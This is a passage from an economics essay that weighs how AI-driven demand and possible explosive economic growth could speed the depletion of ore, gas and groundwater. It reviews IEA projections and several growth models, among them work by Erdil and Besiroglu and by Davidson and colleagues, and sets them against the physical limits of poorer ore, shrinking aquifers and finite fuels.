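For metals, the simplest assumption is that ore grade falls in proportion to the amount mined, so doubling the world's yearly copper output doubles the drag. This is probably too pessimistic, because the average grade of copper mines has fallen more slowly over time even though output kept growing, but it gives a rough idea of what *k* might be.

AI's own demand for energy is small so far. In 2025 the IEA estimated that all data centres, including those not used for AI, consumed about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 percent of the world's total. It expected them to consume 945 terawatt-hours a year by 2030. If gas power stations supplied the whole increase, they would burn roughly 100 billion cubic metres of gas a year, about a ninth of the world's 2024 shale gas production.

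The mining company BHP expected in 2024 that data centres' share of copper demand would rise from under 1 percent to 6 or 7 percent by 2050, which would add only about a quarter of a percentage point a year to demand growth. The IEA estimated that data centres consume around 560 billion litres of water a year, including the water used by their power supply. That is 3.5 percent of what farmers pumped from the High Plains aquifer in 2015. A large data centre above a shrinking aquifer could still greatly affect its neighbours.

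*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) gives a much more alarming picture. Its simulation of the world's energy supply has demand growing by 2 percent a year without AI and by 15 percent with it, until fossil fuels and uranium run out and only renewable energy is left. The reasoning rests on a property of exponential growth. If a resource would last *N* years at today's rate of use, and use grows at a rate *r*, it lasts:

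years = ln(1 + N × r) ÷ r

A supply that would last 1,000 years at today's rate of use lasts 152 years if use grows 2 percent a year and 33 years if it grows 15 percent. Doubling the supply adds less than five years at 15 percent growth. This is why the paper's abstract states that uncertainty about how much coal, oil, gas and uranium remains does not affect its conclusions.

The arithmetic is right, but the 15 percent is an assumption, and a very high one. The abstract says only that AI "could" raise growth in electricity use from 3 to 15 percent a year. Growth of 15 percent for 30 years would multiply demand 66-fold. The IEA's projection implies that data centres will add about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth in electricity use, rather than the 12 assumed here. The simulation also holds both growth rates constant, but higher prices would slow demand long before gas ran out.

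So data centres alone would raise *k* only a little above 1. A *k* of 2 or 3 would require a general economic boom. If AI made the world economy grow by 30 percent a year and materials use grew at the same rate, extraction would triple in just over four years. At 3 percent growth, tripling would take 37 years. Materials use would probably grow more slowly than output, because much of the growth would be in things like software, but even at 15 percent a year extraction would triple in eight years.

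Research can also push *k* below 1. Synthetic ammonia made the depletion of Chilean nitrate almost irrelevant to farmers, and a substitute for copper wiring would have a similar effect. If research rose tenfold, λ were 0.5 and the drag halved, a 40 percent share would fall to 1 percent. At that λ, halving the drag lowers the share as much as quadrupling the amount of research.

Farming is less exposed to a boom. Building data centres would not make crop rust evolve faster, although burning more gas would add to the warming that farm research has to offset. Farming accounts for most of the maintenance research in the estimate for the world economy, so a *k* close to 1 may be a fair assumption for most of that research. The growing season limits farm research, which keeps *M* down. Mining has both slow projects and a drag that rises with demand.

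### What growth economists make of natural resources

A large *k* therefore depends on AI making the whole economy grow much faster, and economists disagree about whether it will. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews the models, whose predictions range from a moderate speed-up to growth rates that increase without limit.

The case for very fast growth depends on feedback, because better AI software adds research labour in a way that better mining equipment does not. In AI research, *R* therefore rises with *T*, and the equation becomes g = c × T^(λ − β), leaving out all other inputs. Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β, meaning that λ ÷ β is above 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites estimates of this ratio between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If the ratio stayed in that range and nothing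 else slowed progress, AI progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

For the US economy as a whole, the ratio is about 0.3, so automated research alone would not set off the same chain reaction there. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which advances in one research sector help the others and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simulation fitted to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and just 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years, meaning that the model's growth rate goes to infinity. In the model, bottlenecks do not change this result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough.

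If they are right, research would never settle to a steady growth rate, and the long-run result above would never apply. The maintenance share would keep falling unless the drag also kept rising. Their condition for explosive growth compares the feedback with the effect of ideas getting harder to find. To account for ore getting poorer, the condition would need an extra form of diminishing returns that worsens as output rises.

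*From AGI to ASI* (2026) is similarly optimistic about research. It suggests that automation could raise research output in every field by far more than the growing difficulty of research lowers it, making that difficulty "perhaps only a minor friction". But it expects the increase to come from more computing power, which requires more chips, copper and power stations, so past some point raising *M* would also raise *k*.

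Erdil and Besiroglu address physical limits most directly, asking whether inputs that people can't produce more of would prevent explosive growth, which they define as growth in world output of more than 30 percent a year. Based on the sunlight that reaches the Earth, they find room to use about 1,000 times as much energy as people use now. They find room for about 67 times as much built-up land, since cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the planet's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. They round the land figure to 100 and argue that output could grow by about that factor before reaching these limits, even without gains in efficiency.

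They also argue from history. Growth has sped up about 30-fold since farming began, and they count one new bottleneck in that time, population growth. A simple rule for estimating the chance of rare events gives a 40 percent probability that another bottleneck will appear before growth speeds up by another factor of ten. After looking at energy, land and construction times, they lower this figure and call it "unlikely" that such limits will block explosive growth.

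This is a good answer to the claim that the planet is too small, but it does not deal with depletion. Sunlight and land do not get worse as people use them, and Erdil and Besiroglu do not examine ore, gas or groundwater. The total amount of copper in the crust also does not help a copper company if most of it is in ordinary rock. And an economy growing 30 percent a year would use up a hundredfold margin in less than 18 years.

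Erdil and Besiroglu's equations suggest that land and natural resources would need a much larger share of income to stop the boom. Explosive growth requires the inputs that people can produce more of, such as machines and AI workers, to have combined returns to scale of at least 0.68. That threshold is 1 minus λ ÷ β, which they put at 0.32 using Bloom's estimate. Nordhaus gave land and natural resources a combined 20 percent of income, which would leave 0.80 for everything else. The share of land and resources would have to reach 32 percent to stop growth from speeding up. That share can rise if other inputs can't easily replace copper or oil, and it would rise fastest during a sudden boom in demand.

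Most sceptics of explosive growth give reasons other than resource depletion. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) replies to Erdil and Besiroglu that their result depends on fragile assumptions about returns to scale, that people can only consume so much, and that AI will speed up growth only temporarily. On resources, it cites the historian Ian Morris, who pointed out that even today's 3.5 percent growth would make the world economy 30 times as large in a century, more than the resources people now use could support. Morris concluded that something profound would have to change, which could include a switch to substitutes.

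The essay's argument about bottlenecks applies to mining better than its remark on resources does. The essay quotes the economist Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, who argues that growth depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". As some goods get very cheap, people spend a larger share of their income on the things that don't. If AI made software, design and most manufacturing nearly free, copper and irrigation water could take up a rising share of spending, even if the ore and the aquifers stayed the same. Companies would have a strong reason to move research towards them. The maintenance share in those sectors could rise during a research boom because maintenance had become more valuable.
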